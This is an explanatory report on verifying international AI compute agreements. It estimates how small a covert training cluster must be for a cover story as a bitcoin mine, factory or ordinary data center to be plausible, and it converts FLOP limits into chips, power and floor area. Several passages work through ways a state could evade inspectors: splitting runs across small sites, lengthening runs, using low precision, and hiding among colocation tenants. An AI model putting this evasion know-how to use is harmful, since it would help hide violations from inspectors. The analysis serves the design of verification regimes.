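# How small an AI training cluster must be before a cover story is plausible

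## What a cover story has to explain, and why size matters

Inspectors checking an international agreement on artificial intelligence come to a building that draws 10 megawatts (MW) of electricity, roughly what 9,000 American homes use. The owner says it is a bitcoin mine, where machines compete for coins by solving the numerical puzzles that keep the bitcoin network running. That may well be true. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, so the average mine is more than seven times as big as this one. But 10 MW could also run about 10,000 of the specialized chips that companies use to train AI systems. If the agreement forbids training above a certain size, the owner may be using the bitcoin story to hide a violation.

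A cover story is a false but ordinary explanation for a facility that outsiders can see. The smaller the facility, the easier the story is to believe. The facility needed to train a dangerous AI system is getting smaller because chips and training methods keep improving.

### Why inspectors would have to look for undeclared facilities

Agreements of this kind are so far only proposals, and most of them focus on hardware. An AI model gets its abilities from a training run, a very long calculation in which chips adjust billions of numbers until the model does well on its training data. The chips are expensive, come from a few factories and take up physical space. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes them the best thing to track, because electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up too little space.

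Owners would report their chips, and inspectors would check the reports. An undeclared facility is an unreported site with AI chips. Baker and colleagues argue that these sites matter because a state that wants to cheat will choose the route that inspectors watch least well. The chance of catching a violation is therefore roughly the chance of catching it on that route. Perfect monitoring of the reported sites would mostly push the cheating elsewhere.

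*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how an early nuclear inspection system, built around the sites that states had declared, repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon despite inspections. Governments then gave inspectors wider powers, and Baker knows of no major failure of the stronger system. The comparison makes AI inspection look a little easier than it is, because uranium enrichment scatters particles that inspectors can detect from some distance, and AI chips have no obvious counterpart.

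Koopmanschap and Barten split the job into preventing misuse of monitored chips, preventing new chips from being diverted, and finding chips that are already hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the limit on computing is lowered. Chips in a monitored building stay monitored however low the limit is, but a lower limit means searching for smaller unreported buildings, which are harder to tell apart from their neighbors.

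### Chips, operations and megawatts

A cluster is a set of chips that work together under one owner, and a data center is the site that holds one or more clusters. FLOP counts the arithmetic operations in a training run, and FLOP/s is the number of operations a cluster performs each second. Speed multiplied by time gives the total, so a cluster half as fast can do the same run in twice the time. A compute threshold is a level, in FLOP or FLOP/s, above which an agreement forbids an activity or requires it to be monitored.

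Proposals disagree about where that line should be. In Koopmanschap and Barten's list, one proposal bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, another above 10²⁵, and two more above 10²⁷. Two proposals also cap the speed of a cluster, at 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s. One would start monitoring at just 16 H100s. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, so the two speed caps equal roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. The supposed bitcoin mine is right at the lower cap. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers, which is too small a cluster to need a cover story.

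Newer chips are faster, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would give the same computing speed. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a chart of known AI sites, converts chips by their speed in 8-bit arithmetic.

Outsiders can estimate a cluster's electricity use more easily than its chip count, but a power figure can mean either IT power or facility power. IT power is what the computers draw, while facility power is the total drawn from the grid, including cooling and losses. The research group Epoch AI, which maps large AI data centers, puts facility power 20 to 50% above IT power. If the 10 MW in the example is facility power, the computers get between 6.7 and 8.3 MW.

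How much computing a megawatt buys also depends on the chips. In late 2026 the largest site on Epoch AI's list by IT power was Amazon's New Carlisle data center, which serves the AI company Anthropic, with 1,037 MW and 818,000 H100e. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 had 1.11 million H100e on 946 MW, about 50% more computing per watt. As this ratio, called hardware efficiency, rises, a building can hold a more powerful cluster with the same electricity bill. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little training compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of capability.

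These two sites also give an idea of frontier scale, which is the size of the largest clusters and training runs at a given date. In late 2026, frontier scale was about a hundred times that of the building in the example.

### Three ways to break the rule

A covert run is a training run that breaks an agreement and that its owner hides from the other parties. A state could try one in a hidden building, in a visible building with a false stated purpose, or in a data center it has declared. A different constraint limits the run's size in each case.

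Construction and supply constrain hidden buildings. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) consider an extreme case, a training run on 100,000 H100e in sealed pods on the seabed. They allow 75 to 100 pods and 150 to 200 MW, which is rather more power per chip than in the bitcoin example. Power and cooling would be manageable, but repairs would be difficult. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected interruptions stopped the work 419 times in 54 days, and many common network faults need a person to unplug or clean something. Construction would also be conspicuous, because only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay power cables. Repairs would be much easier at an underground site. The number of similar-looking honest facilities doesn't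 matter for either kind of site, because both depend on no one seeing the building.

If the building is visible, its operator has to lie about what happens inside, and might claim it is a bitcoin mine, a factory, or an ordinary cloud data center with no AI chips. Teague and colleagues think this is easier than going underground, because equipment arrives in ordinary shipments and nobody wonders about the staff. They give the point only a few lines and no calculation, so it is best taken as an informed judgment. The size of real facilities of the same kind limits how large the disguised one can be. A 10 MW bitcoin mine would be ordinary, but a 2,000 MW one would be four times as large as the biggest in the American count.

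Inside a declared data center, the owner has to disguise only the work, and can hide only as much as the inspectors' margin of error allows. Suppose inspectors can account for 99% of the computing done at a site with a million H100e. The missing 1% is 10,000 H100e, as much as the whole supposed bitcoin mine. Baker and colleagues expect that small violations could fall within the margin of error of power meters and similar sensors. They also point out that a cheater could combine small amounts from declared and undeclared clusters, so they suggest leaving a buffer by setting the limit for each kind below the overall limit, for instance at half.

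### When a cover story is plausible

A cover story mainly has to explain the visible building. It is plausible when many legitimate facilities have the same size and appearance and checking them all would cost too much.

The cost condition matters more than it might seem to. Suppose inspectors may enter 50 sites a year, chosen at random from a group that includes one false one. If the group has 137 sites, they have more than a one-in-three chance of reaching the false one in the first year, and they will have seen every site within three years. If the group has 10,000 sites, the chance in a year is 0.5%. A false site is therefore hard to hide among 137 mines if inspectors can go inside, but fairly easy to hide there if they can only look from above.

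Whether inspectors can go inside is partly a political matter. Baker reports that under the older nuclear agreements, inspectors could in principle demand a special inspection of a suspect site, but in practice they needed credible evidence of a violation first, and they seldom asked. They could also ask for explanations, which sometimes worked surprisingly well. Syria told the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, that some material was for radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration.

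Besides size and paperwork, a cover story has to fit several things that outsiders can measure or ask about:

- Almost all the electricity that enters a computing facility leaves it as heat, and at 10 MW that usually takes cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which Koopmanschap and Barten consider odd on a building of only 2,000 square meters.
- The power load of a training cluster hardly changes between day and night, which suits a bitcoin mine, a smelter or a cold store but not a factory that works one shift.
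- The heavy network traffic of a training run stays inside the building unless the run spans several sites, and low-communication training, in which distant groups of chips exchange data only rarely, needs much less traffic even then.
- A bitcoin mine earns coins roughly in proportion to its computing speed, so its owner should be able to show a steady income of about the right size.

The three usual cover stories differ in how much they can explain. A bitcoin mine would explain the power use and the heat, but its owner would have to account for the income, and inspectors who got inside could tell the difference, because bitcoin mining chips can do only one kind of calculation and cannot train AI. A factory can explain a large power supply more easily than it can explain rows of chillers. An ordinary data center is the hardest cover for inspectors to deal with, since it explains nearly everything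 except the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that more than 80% of data center electricity went to uses other than AI at that time. They add that some of these sites run classified government networks, whose owners would be unlikely to welcome inspectors.

### How far up the scale does disguise work?

Some researchers think even the largest projects might be disguised. Teague and colleagues consider industrial disguise the easiest way to conceal a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding that many chips would be difficult but cannot rule it out. Scher and Thiergart write that covertly setting up hundreds of megawatts would be non-trivial for a state but "seems feasible".

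The paper's argument depends on splitting the run across 20 sites, each with 5,000 H100s and drawing about 6 MW. The paper estimates that a government could afford this even if it cost 30% more than a single site. This supports the case for 20 small cover stories, rather than one for an enormous site. The argument also dates from 2024, when a run on 100,000 H100e was close to frontier scale. By late 2026, a run that size would have used less than a tenth of Colossus 2.

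A state would also need the chips, and some chips do leave official channels. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025, enough for at least 29 buildings like the one in the example. Smuggled chips may not be hidden, let alone kept in one place. But they are a problem for chip accounting, which traces AI chips from factory to owner so that the number missing sets an upper limit on how many anyone could be hiding.

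The opposing view is that disguise matters mainly for projects smaller than the largest ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) summarizes a proposal for a US–China agreement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It argues that most AI chips are hard to hide because they sit in data centers the size of small cities that use whole power plants' worth of electricity. Sales records would lead inspectors to most of the rest. The group thinks inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, although in *Additional research for Plan A* it admits to substantial uncertainty about secret projects. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* similarly says the chillers at the largest sites are too big to conceal easily. Astral Codex Ten concludes that an agreement between states that do not trust each other will become impossible once academic-grade hardware is enough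 to train a dangerous model, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

One weakness in the evidence for this second view is that the giant data centers are easy to find partly because their owners had no reason to hide them. The list of known sites also leans heavily towards the United States, and only three of the 86 sites in Globaia's chart are Chinese. We can't learn much from these sites about what a government would build after signing an agreement it meant to break.

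The two sides are also partly addressing different questions. One asks whether a state could assemble a great many chips across several ordinary-looking sites, and the other asks whether it could disguise one enormous site. Much therefore depends on how much computing a dangerous model needs and whether it all has to be in one place. If the model needs a million H100e on a single site, the cover story has to explain about 1,000 MW, twice as much as the largest mine in the American count, but if 10,000 are enough, it has to explain only 10 MW.

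## Calculating the chips, power and floor area of a training run

Most proposals for limiting AI training set the limit in FLOP, which nobody can measure from outside a building. A short formula converts FLOP to power and floor area, which outsiders can measure, but it requires several assumptions that can change the answer by a factor of ten or more.

### From operations to chips

The number of chips that a training run needs is:

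chips = training FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s per chip × share of peak achieved × seconds)

A chip's peak speed is on its data sheet. For an H100, it is about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. Real clusters fall well short of the peak because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) assumes 50% of the peak and calls its assumptions "realistic but optimistic", so 40% is a sensible working figure. The paper is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt work on AI far more capable than people.

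One H100 running at 40% of its peak performs about 3.4 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days. Dividing the total operations in the training run by that number gives the number of chips needed. In the table, server power is 1.3 kW per chip, and facility power also includes the other equipment and the cooling.

| Training run | H100s for 100 days | Server power | Facility power | Floor area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
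| 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 0.4 MW | 0.5–0.6 MW | 60 m² |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 4 MW | 5–6 MW | 600 m² |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | 38 MW | 50–60 MW | 6,000 m² |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 290,000 | 380 MW | 500–600 MW | 60,000 m² |

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that xAI trained Grok 4, released in 2025, with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on roughly 100,000 H100e. Under the assumptions above, that training run would have taken 146 days.

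Run length is the easiest of these numbers for a cheater to change. If the developer takes a year instead of 100 days, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs only about 8,000 H100s, whose servers draw about 10 MW. With cooling and other overhead, the site would draw 14 to 16 MW from the grid, not much more than the supposed bitcoin mine would. A company with competitors would hate to wait that long because training methods improve so much in a year, but a state that has signed an agreement to stop may have fewer rivals to worry about.

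### Why one kilowatt per H100 is too low

An H100 server draws more than 1 kW per chip. Nvidia's *Planning a Data Center Deployment* lists 326.4 kW for 32 servers with eight H100s each, or 1.275 kW per chip. This figure includes the processors, memory and network cards that share the server with the AI chips. The common estimate of 1 kW per H100, which Koopmanschap and Barten use when they equate 10,000 H100e with 10 MW, makes the arithmetic easy but is too low even for the servers alone.

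Epoch AI multiplies server power by 1.14 to get the IT power of the whole site, or about 1.45 kW per H100. It then multiplies by the ratio of peak facility power to IT power, which it assumes is 1.2 at the largest cloud companies and 1.4 elsewhere. Each H100 therefore draws between 1.7 and 2.0 kW from the grid. A covert operator would probably be at the upper end, because the low ratios come from companies that have spent years improving their cooling.

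So 10,000 actual H100s need 17 to 20 MW, and the 10 MW bitcoin mine can power only about 5,000. Teague and colleagues allowed 150 to 200 MW for 100,000 H100e on the seabed, which looks high by the shorthand but is about right for H100s. Scher and Thiergart gave each of their 20 covert sites 5,000 H100s and about 6 MW, which covers little more than the servers. Each site would draw 9 or 10 MW from the grid, about as much as the bitcoin mine.

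The shorthand works better for H100-equivalents (H100e) in a fleet of mixed ages. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) calculates about 945 H100e per megawatt of IT power, or 1.06 kW each, for a mix of Nvidia chips like the one OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Individual sites use more or less power than that. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* lists 276,000 H100e on 340 MW, or 1.23 kW each, for a SpaceXAI site that still has many H100s. The newer chips at Colossus 2 need 0.85 kW per H100e. None of these figures includes cooling.

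### Floor area

Ten thousand H100e fit in a building of roughly 2,000 square meters, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, who cite Joshua Clymer's work on recognizing data centers in satellite images. A hundred fit in a 12-meter container. The two figures roughly agree, at 0.2 and 0.3 square meters per chip. At these densities, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on H100s takes three containers, and one of 10²⁶ FLOP takes a building a little smaller than a soccer field.

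The computers fill only a small part of this space. Nvidia's layout puts up to four H100 servers in each rack, or server cabinet, and adds two racks for networking, storage and management for every 256 chips. A cluster of 10,000 H100s therefore needs about 390 racks. At 0.72 square meters each, they cover 280 square meters, or a seventh of the building. Aisles, electrical rooms and cooling equipment take up most of the rest.

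An owner can also spread the servers over more racks. Nvidia's layout allows for a single H100 server per rack, which draws 10.2 kW, and Epoch AI says 10 kW is common for racks in data centers that do no AI work. Inspectors therefore can't rule out H100s just because a building supplies little power to each rack. However, Nvidia's *White Space Infrastructure* warns that cables lose performance with length, so the racks of a cluster have to stay fairly close together.

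### The same calculation for a 2026 chip

The H100 is now several generations old. Nvidia sells its current chip, Rubin, in a rack of 72 called the Vera Rubin NVL72. Each chip has a 16-bit peak of 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about four times that of an H100.

Running for 100 days at 40% of peak, one of these racks performs almost exactly 10²⁴ FLOP, and the MIRI draft caps training runs at that size. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 100 racks in the same time, and 10²⁷ would take about 1,000. The version of the rack in GIGABYTE's *AI DLC Rack NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* is 60 cm wide, 120 cm deep and 2.3 meters tall.

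Estimates of the power per chip vary. *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, a plan from the server maker Supermicro, sizes the cooling for 227 kW per rack, or 3.2 kW per chip. For a different Rubin server, Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* gives about 225 kW for a rack of 64 chips, or 3.5 kW per chip. If Epoch AI's multipliers also hold for Rubin, a chip that uses 3.2 kW in the rack draws 4.3 to 5.0 kW from the grid. Supermicro's full plan is at the bottom of that range, with 5 MW for 1,152 chips, or 4.3 kW each. Nvidia's figure for a large site is much lower, at 100 MW for 40,000 chips, or 2.5 kW each. That is less than Supermicro allows for the rack alone, so Nvidia presumably assumes the chips won't all draw full power at once.

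With the higher estimates, 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days takes 31 to 36 MW from the grid with Rubins, compared with 50 to 60 MW with H100s. The saving in space is far larger, since the Rubins would fill about 100 server racks and the H100s more than 900.

Moving from the H100 to Rubin reduces the floor area needed for the same amount of 16-bit arithmetic by a factor of about nine, but reduces the power by a factor of only about 1.6. Rubin does about 1.6 times as much of this arithmetic per watt, which saves both power and space. Nvidia also fits 5.6 times as much power into each rack, 227 kW compared with 41 kW in the densest H100 layout, which saves only space. Multiplying 1.6 by 5.6 gives the factor of nine.

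Packing chips more tightly shrinks the building less than it shrinks the racks, because the chillers, generators and transformers still have to match the power load. The 10,000 H100e that once needed 2,000 square meters would now fit in about 35 Rubin racks on 25 square meters of floor, but the equipment around them would still have to handle more than 10 MW. Detection tests would be needed to determine whether a small building with that much machinery beside it is easier or harder to notice than a large one.

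### How much the assumptions matter

The share of peak performance that the chips achieve affects the chip count less than the other inputs do. Training with 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days takes 39,000 H100s at 30% of peak and 23,000 at 50%. A badly run cluster could fall below 30%, but one run by a state with good engineers probably wouldn't.

Numerical precision affects the chip count more. Epoch AI believes that most of the largest training runs now use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so a run needs half as many chips if it achieves the same share of peak speed. The gain is larger on a Rubin, whose 8-bit peak of 17.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more than four times its 16-bit peak. Nvidia also lists a 4-bit training format that is twice as fast as 8-bit.

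This table shows how the assumptions combine for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP:

| Precision, share of peak, length | H100s | Facility power | Rubins | Facility power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 30%, 50 days | 78,000 | 136–159 MW | 19,300 | 83–97 MW |
| 16-bit, 40%, 100 days | 29,000 | 50–60 MW | 7,200 | 31–36 MW |
| 8-bit, 40%, 100 days | 14,600 | 25–30 MW | 1,650 | 7–8 MW |
| 16-bit, 40%, one year | 8,000 | 14–16 MW | 2,000 | 9–10 MW |
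| 8-bit, 50%, one year | 3,200 | 6–7 MW | 360 | 1.6–1.8 MW |

The same run can therefore occupy either a site that draws as much power as a small town or five cabinets in a back room. The bottom right corner is probably too optimistic, since it assumes that a Rubin can sustain half of its 8-bit peak for a year, which can't be confirmed from a data sheet. Some indirect evidence suggests that much of the extra speed is usable. Nvidia projects that training a very large model will take a quarter as many Rubins as GB200s, the previous generation, which is close to the 3.5-fold reduction expected from the 8-bit figures. But this is a seller's projection, and it may assume 4-bit arithmetic for part of the work.

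The number of H100-equivalents (H100e) a chip counts as also depends on the numerical precision used to compare speeds. Epoch AI uses 8-bit speed, which makes one Rubin worth almost nine H100s. By 16-bit speed, it is worth just over four. Scher and colleagues define the unit both by 16-bit speed and by a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits it works with. These definitions agree for an H100 but not for a Rubin. Their draft treaty lets people keep up to 16 H100e without monitoring, which allows three Rubins by the first definition but only one by the second, if the second uses 8-bit speed. A treaty would have to specify which definition applies.

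The draft defines training totals more carefully. It counts each operation in full even when the numbers are low-precision, so a developer can't halve the official size of a run by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, although the switch still halves the cluster the run needs.

### What the proposed limits allow

Four proposals on Koopmanschap and Barten's list set numerical limits: the MIRI draft, *Building the Pause Button* by Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues (2025), and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025). The table converts their limits into chips and grid power, using 16-bit speeds throughout and assuming runs of 100 days at 40% of peak.

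| Limit | H100s | Facility power | Rubins | Facility power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster of 16 H100e | 16 | 0.03 MW | 4 | 0.02 MW |
| Cluster of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 100 | 0.2 MW | 25 | 0.1 MW |
| Cluster of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 1,000 | 2 MW | 250 | 1 MW |
| Cluster of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 10,000 | 18–21 MW | 2,500 | 11–13 MW |
| Cluster of 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 100,000 | 180–210 MW | 25,000 | 110–130 MW |
| Run of 10²³ FLOP | 29 | 0.05–0.06 MW | 7 | 0.03–0.04 MW |
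| Run of 10²⁴ FLOP | 290 | 0.5–0.6 MW | 72 | 0.3–0.4 MW |
| Run of 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,900 | 5–6 MW | 720 | 3–4 MW |
| Run of 10²⁷ FLOP | 290,000 | 500–600 MW | 72,000 | 310–360 MW |

The MIRI draft is the strictest. It would ban new runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²² FLOP, as well as any cluster larger than 16 H100e. Sixteen H100s draw about 20 kW in their servers and cost around $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues calculate that such a cluster would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, using 8-bit numbers at 50% of peak. With 16-bit numbers at 40% of peak, reaching 10²⁴ would take five years. They accept that people could pass the lower limit on unmonitored chips, and rely on the time required to keep them from passing the higher one.

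The draft also bans using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further, and this may be the hardest of its rules to enforce. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models from before mid-2025 that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Developers have published many of the finished models, so a cheater could start from one of those. Breaking the rule would take about 30 H100s for 100 days, and these would fit in four servers, too few to require a disguised building.

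The limits are this low mainly because nobody knows how much computing a dangerous model needs. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* compares setting them to driving in fog towards a cliff. The paper assumes that an agreement would take one or two years to come into force, by which time the same amount of computing would produce a better model. For comparison, it estimates that DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two models that were close to the best of 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP respectively. A run at the paper's limit would cost around a million dollars. The paper acknowledges that higher limits would be easier to monitor, because 100,000 chips are much more noticeable than 1,000, but deliberately gives this little weight. It also concedes that inspectors probably could not monitor the 16-chip limit reliably.

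Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* would regulate runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and ban those above 10²⁷. With H100s and a normal schedule, exceeding the 10²⁷ limit takes a site of at least 500 MW, and 500 MW is the size of the biggest bitcoin mine in the American count.

Limits on speed can be tighter than limits on total compute. Miotti and colleagues would ban clusters faster than 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, and a cluster just below that speed would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP at 40% of peak. A cheater would therefore have to break the speed cap first, at around 20 MW with H100s or 12 MW with Rubins. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably trained GPT-4, its best model of 2023, on a cluster of 7.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which the cap would still allow and which would now fit in 26 Rubin racks.

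The cap in *Keep the Future Human* is ten times higher, at 10²⁰ FLOP/s, and applies to running AI models rather than training them. Ordinary projects are already reaching it. A Japanese national AI project will have 27,500 Rubin chips from Nvidia, with a combined 16-bit speed of 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. A cluster at the cap would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about 290 days if its owner used it for training instead.

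The 10 MW building with the bitcoin cover story would break some of these rules and not others. Filled with H100s, it could complete a run of 6 to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. With about 2,000 Rubins and 8-bit numbers, it could complete a run of 4 to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, again at 40% of peak. The Rubin run would be more than 400 times the limit in the MIRI draft, but only about half of what Miotti and colleagues would allow.

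## Counts of the mines, data centers and factories a cluster could pass for

A 10 MW building is easier to pass off as something innocent in a country with a thousand similar buildings than in one with ten. Those buildings are hard to count because no one keeps a worldwide register of data centers or mines, many companies don't publish the size of their sites, and hardly anyone sorts factories by electricity use. The existing counts are rough, but they show large differences between the three covers.

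### Data centers

*Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) estimated that the world had 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 MW. Of these, 225 to 1,100 were between 10 and 100 MW, and 110 to 225 were above 100 MW. Sizes are measured by facility power. Each count is a 70% confidence interval, so the true number could easily be outside it.

To estimate the number of the largest sites, they added up the data centers that big technology companies report and checked the result against the industry's total electricity use. Their best guesses were 140 sites above 100 MW and about 400 between 10 and 100 MW. They expected to have missed many sites, especially those in China and small ones that companies run for themselves. Other totals from that time differ by a factor of four. Statista listed just under 5,000 data centers, while a count of shared data centers by 451 Research implies about 21,000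 of all kinds.

The number of data centers above 10 MW has almost certainly grown since Pilz and Heim's estimate. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) lists 403 American sites belonging to the largest cloud companies. The median site uses 209 GWh a year, an average of 24 MW, and three-quarters average more than about 15 MW. That makes around 300 sites above 10 MW in one country and one part of the industry, almost as many as the low end of Pilz and Heim's estimate for the whole world. The study estimated the capacity of some sites with a statistical model whose typical error was 8 MW, so figures for individual sites are rough.

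Inspectors could sort sites by how much power they draw per square meter of building. In the same study, the median site draws 1.56 kW per square meter, and a quarter of the sites draw more than 2.14 kW. A 2,000-square-meter building drawing 10 MW would use 5 kW per square meter, which is unusual even for a cloud company.

For sites of around 1 MW, the best evidence comes from the European Union. Since 2024, EU law has required data centers with at least 500 kW of IT power to report their size and energy use. In the first round, 698 sites gave their size, according to the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025):

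| IT power | Reporting data centers |
|---|---|
| 0.1–0.5 MW | 101 |
| 0.5–1 MW | 140 |
| 1–2 MW | 185 |
| 2–10 MW | 217 |
| Over 10 MW | 55 |

Europe has about eight sites above 1 MW for each one above 10 MW. If that ratio holds for the rest of the world, Pilz and Heim's 335 to 1,325 sites above 10 MW imply roughly 3,000 to 11,000 above 1 MW. This range is narrower than Koopmanschap and Barten's 1,325 to 30,000, but it depends on Europe being typical, and the United States probably has a higher proportion of giant sites.

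Most data centers in the EU did not report. The Commission's researchers estimated that there were 2,199, of which 770, or 35%, reported. Six countries supplied no usable data, and in Ireland only 18 of an estimated 123 data centers reported. If the data centers that did not report are similar in size to those that did, the EU has about 170 sites above 10 MW. This roughly agrees with Pilz and Heim's estimate that a quarter of the world's data centers are in Europe.

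Some of the reported numbers must also be wrong. Operators report an average of 17 MW of installed IT power per site, but the average site uses only enough energy for a steady 2.3 MW. A few operators probably entered the wrong units. Uptime Institute's September 2026 update, *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data*, found that the second round of reports had not settled doubts about the register and that confidentiality had also become a problem.

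Counts of data centers in the Netherlands vary widely by source. In 2024 the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, found 80 Dutch sites in the register, compared with 128 in the national trade association's count and 296 in a commercial directory. The Commission's researchers settled on 192. A suspicious building would have a good chance of being missing from any one of these lists, so an inspector would learn very little from its absence.

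The EU register also has a gap in the category a government would be most likely to use as cover, because data centers that work only for defense or civil protection don't have to publish anything. The United States has several thousand government data centers. Most are small, but Pilz and Heim mention one high-security campus, the Bumblehive, with a capacity of 65 MW.

Counting buildings also understates the number of possible hiding places, because many data centers have more than one occupant. In a colocation center, the owner provides space, power and cooling, and other companies bring their own servers. These centers make up 54% of the sites in the EU register, and their owners often lack the data to report what the servers are doing. A covert cluster could belong to one of many tenants in a building whose owner reports honestly but doesn't know about it.

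### Cryptocurrency mines

*Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024), published by the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), is the main count of US cryptocurrency mines. EIA found 137 mines by searching company accounts, news stories, trade publications and letters from mining companies to members of Congress. It could establish the capacity of 101 of them, which totaled 10,275 MW, an average of about 102 MW per mine.

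The two largest mines are in Rockdale, Texas, on the site of a former aluminum smelter, and each can draw up to 500 MW. The other 99 can draw 9,275 MW combined, so at most 92 of them can be above 100 MW. The true number is probably a few dozen, since 92 mines of that size would leave almost no power for the remaining seven.

Figures from New York suggest a similar average. The Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026) reports that 11 mining companies in the state have a combined demand of 7.7 TWh a year. That averages about 80 MW per company, though some may have several sites.

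EIA's list leaves out most small mines. A mine can be anything from one machine in a bedroom to a campus with 100,000 of them, and EIA says it cannot easily pick out the small ones from among millions of electricity customers. Mines can also move, because the machines often sit in shipping containers that their owners can truck to wherever power is cheaper. The list is therefore fairly good for mines big enough to appear in the press or in company accounts, but nearly useless for 1 MW mines.

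To get a better count, EIA planned a compulsory monthly survey starting in February 2024, but mining companies challenged it in court and the agency withdrew it on March 1. By April 2026 EIA had not tried again, according to the Congressional Research Service. It has started three voluntary pilot studies of data centers instead.

Outside the United States, researchers have estimates of mining power by country but no good counts of mines. In a 2024 survey covering about 48% of the bitcoin network, American companies accounted for 75.4% of the electricity use, followed by companies from Canada (7.1%), Paraguay (3.4%), Norway (2.8%) and Kazakhstan (2.6%). The survey assigned mines to the country of the company's headquarters, so some of the electricity in the American share was probably used in other countries. An estimate for December 2021 gave the United States only 38%.

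EIA assumes that mines run at about 80% of capacity, so the American mines it measured use around 8,200 MW. If that is 75.4% of the world total, mines elsewhere use roughly 2,700 MW, as much as 33 mines of average American size. If it is 38%, they use as much as about 165 such mines. The mines abroad may well be smaller and more numerous.

Bitcoin mining is a much more plausible cover in some countries than in others. If the survey's shares are right, all of Norway's bitcoin mines use about 300 MW. A 100 MW cluster disguised as a Norwegian mine would appear to make up a third of the national industry, and people in that industry would wonder who owned it. China banned cryptocurrency transactions in 2021, and although some miners carried on illegally, a company there can hardly offer a bitcoin mine as an innocent explanation.

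Inspectors can also compare a mine's power use with its neighbors'. Many miners in Texas switch off when electricity is expensive, and the grid operator pays some of them to be ready to do so. A mine that ran through every price spike would make less money than its competitors. An AI cluster posing as a mine could also pause, but each pause would delay training.

### Factories, hospitals and cold stores

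Factories are the hardest of the three groups to count. Koopmanschap and Barten list the kinds of business that use power day and night, but don't say how many there are of each. At 10 MW, the list includes smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospital or university campuses. At 1 MW, it includes single hospitals, hotels, cold stores, telephone exchanges and supermarkets with a lot of refrigeration.

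National electricity use at least sets an upper limit on the number of sites. EIA puts average American demand at about 450,000 MW, and businesses use a little over 60% of that, or roughly 280,000 MW. That is enough for at most 28,000 business sites averaging 10 MW, or 280,000 averaging 1 MW. The true numbers are much lower, perhaps by a factor of ten, because sites of every size share the same total.

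The same limit at 0.1 MW is 2.8 million. Koopmanschap and Barten write that millions of commercial customers have loads of this size, but their source is a table of buildings. The federal survey behind it found 5.9 million commercial buildings in 2018, most of them shops and offices that use far less than 0.1 MW. Steady loads of that size more likely number several hundred thousand, which is still too many for inspectors to visit.

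Buildings that merely look right are more common. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 43% of American commercial buildings, or about 2.5 million, have packaged air-conditioning units like those that would cool a 0.1 MW cluster. Only 3%, or about 180,000, have the central chillers that a 1 MW cluster would probably need.

Very few factories draw hundreds of megawatts. Making a tonne of aluminum takes about 14 MWh, so a smelter that makes 220,000 tonnes a year draws around 350 MW continuously. The United States had only four working smelters in 2025. Steel plants that melt scrap in electric furnaces are more common, with about 100 in the country, but the average one draws only a few tens of megawatts, and its load swings with each batch of steel.

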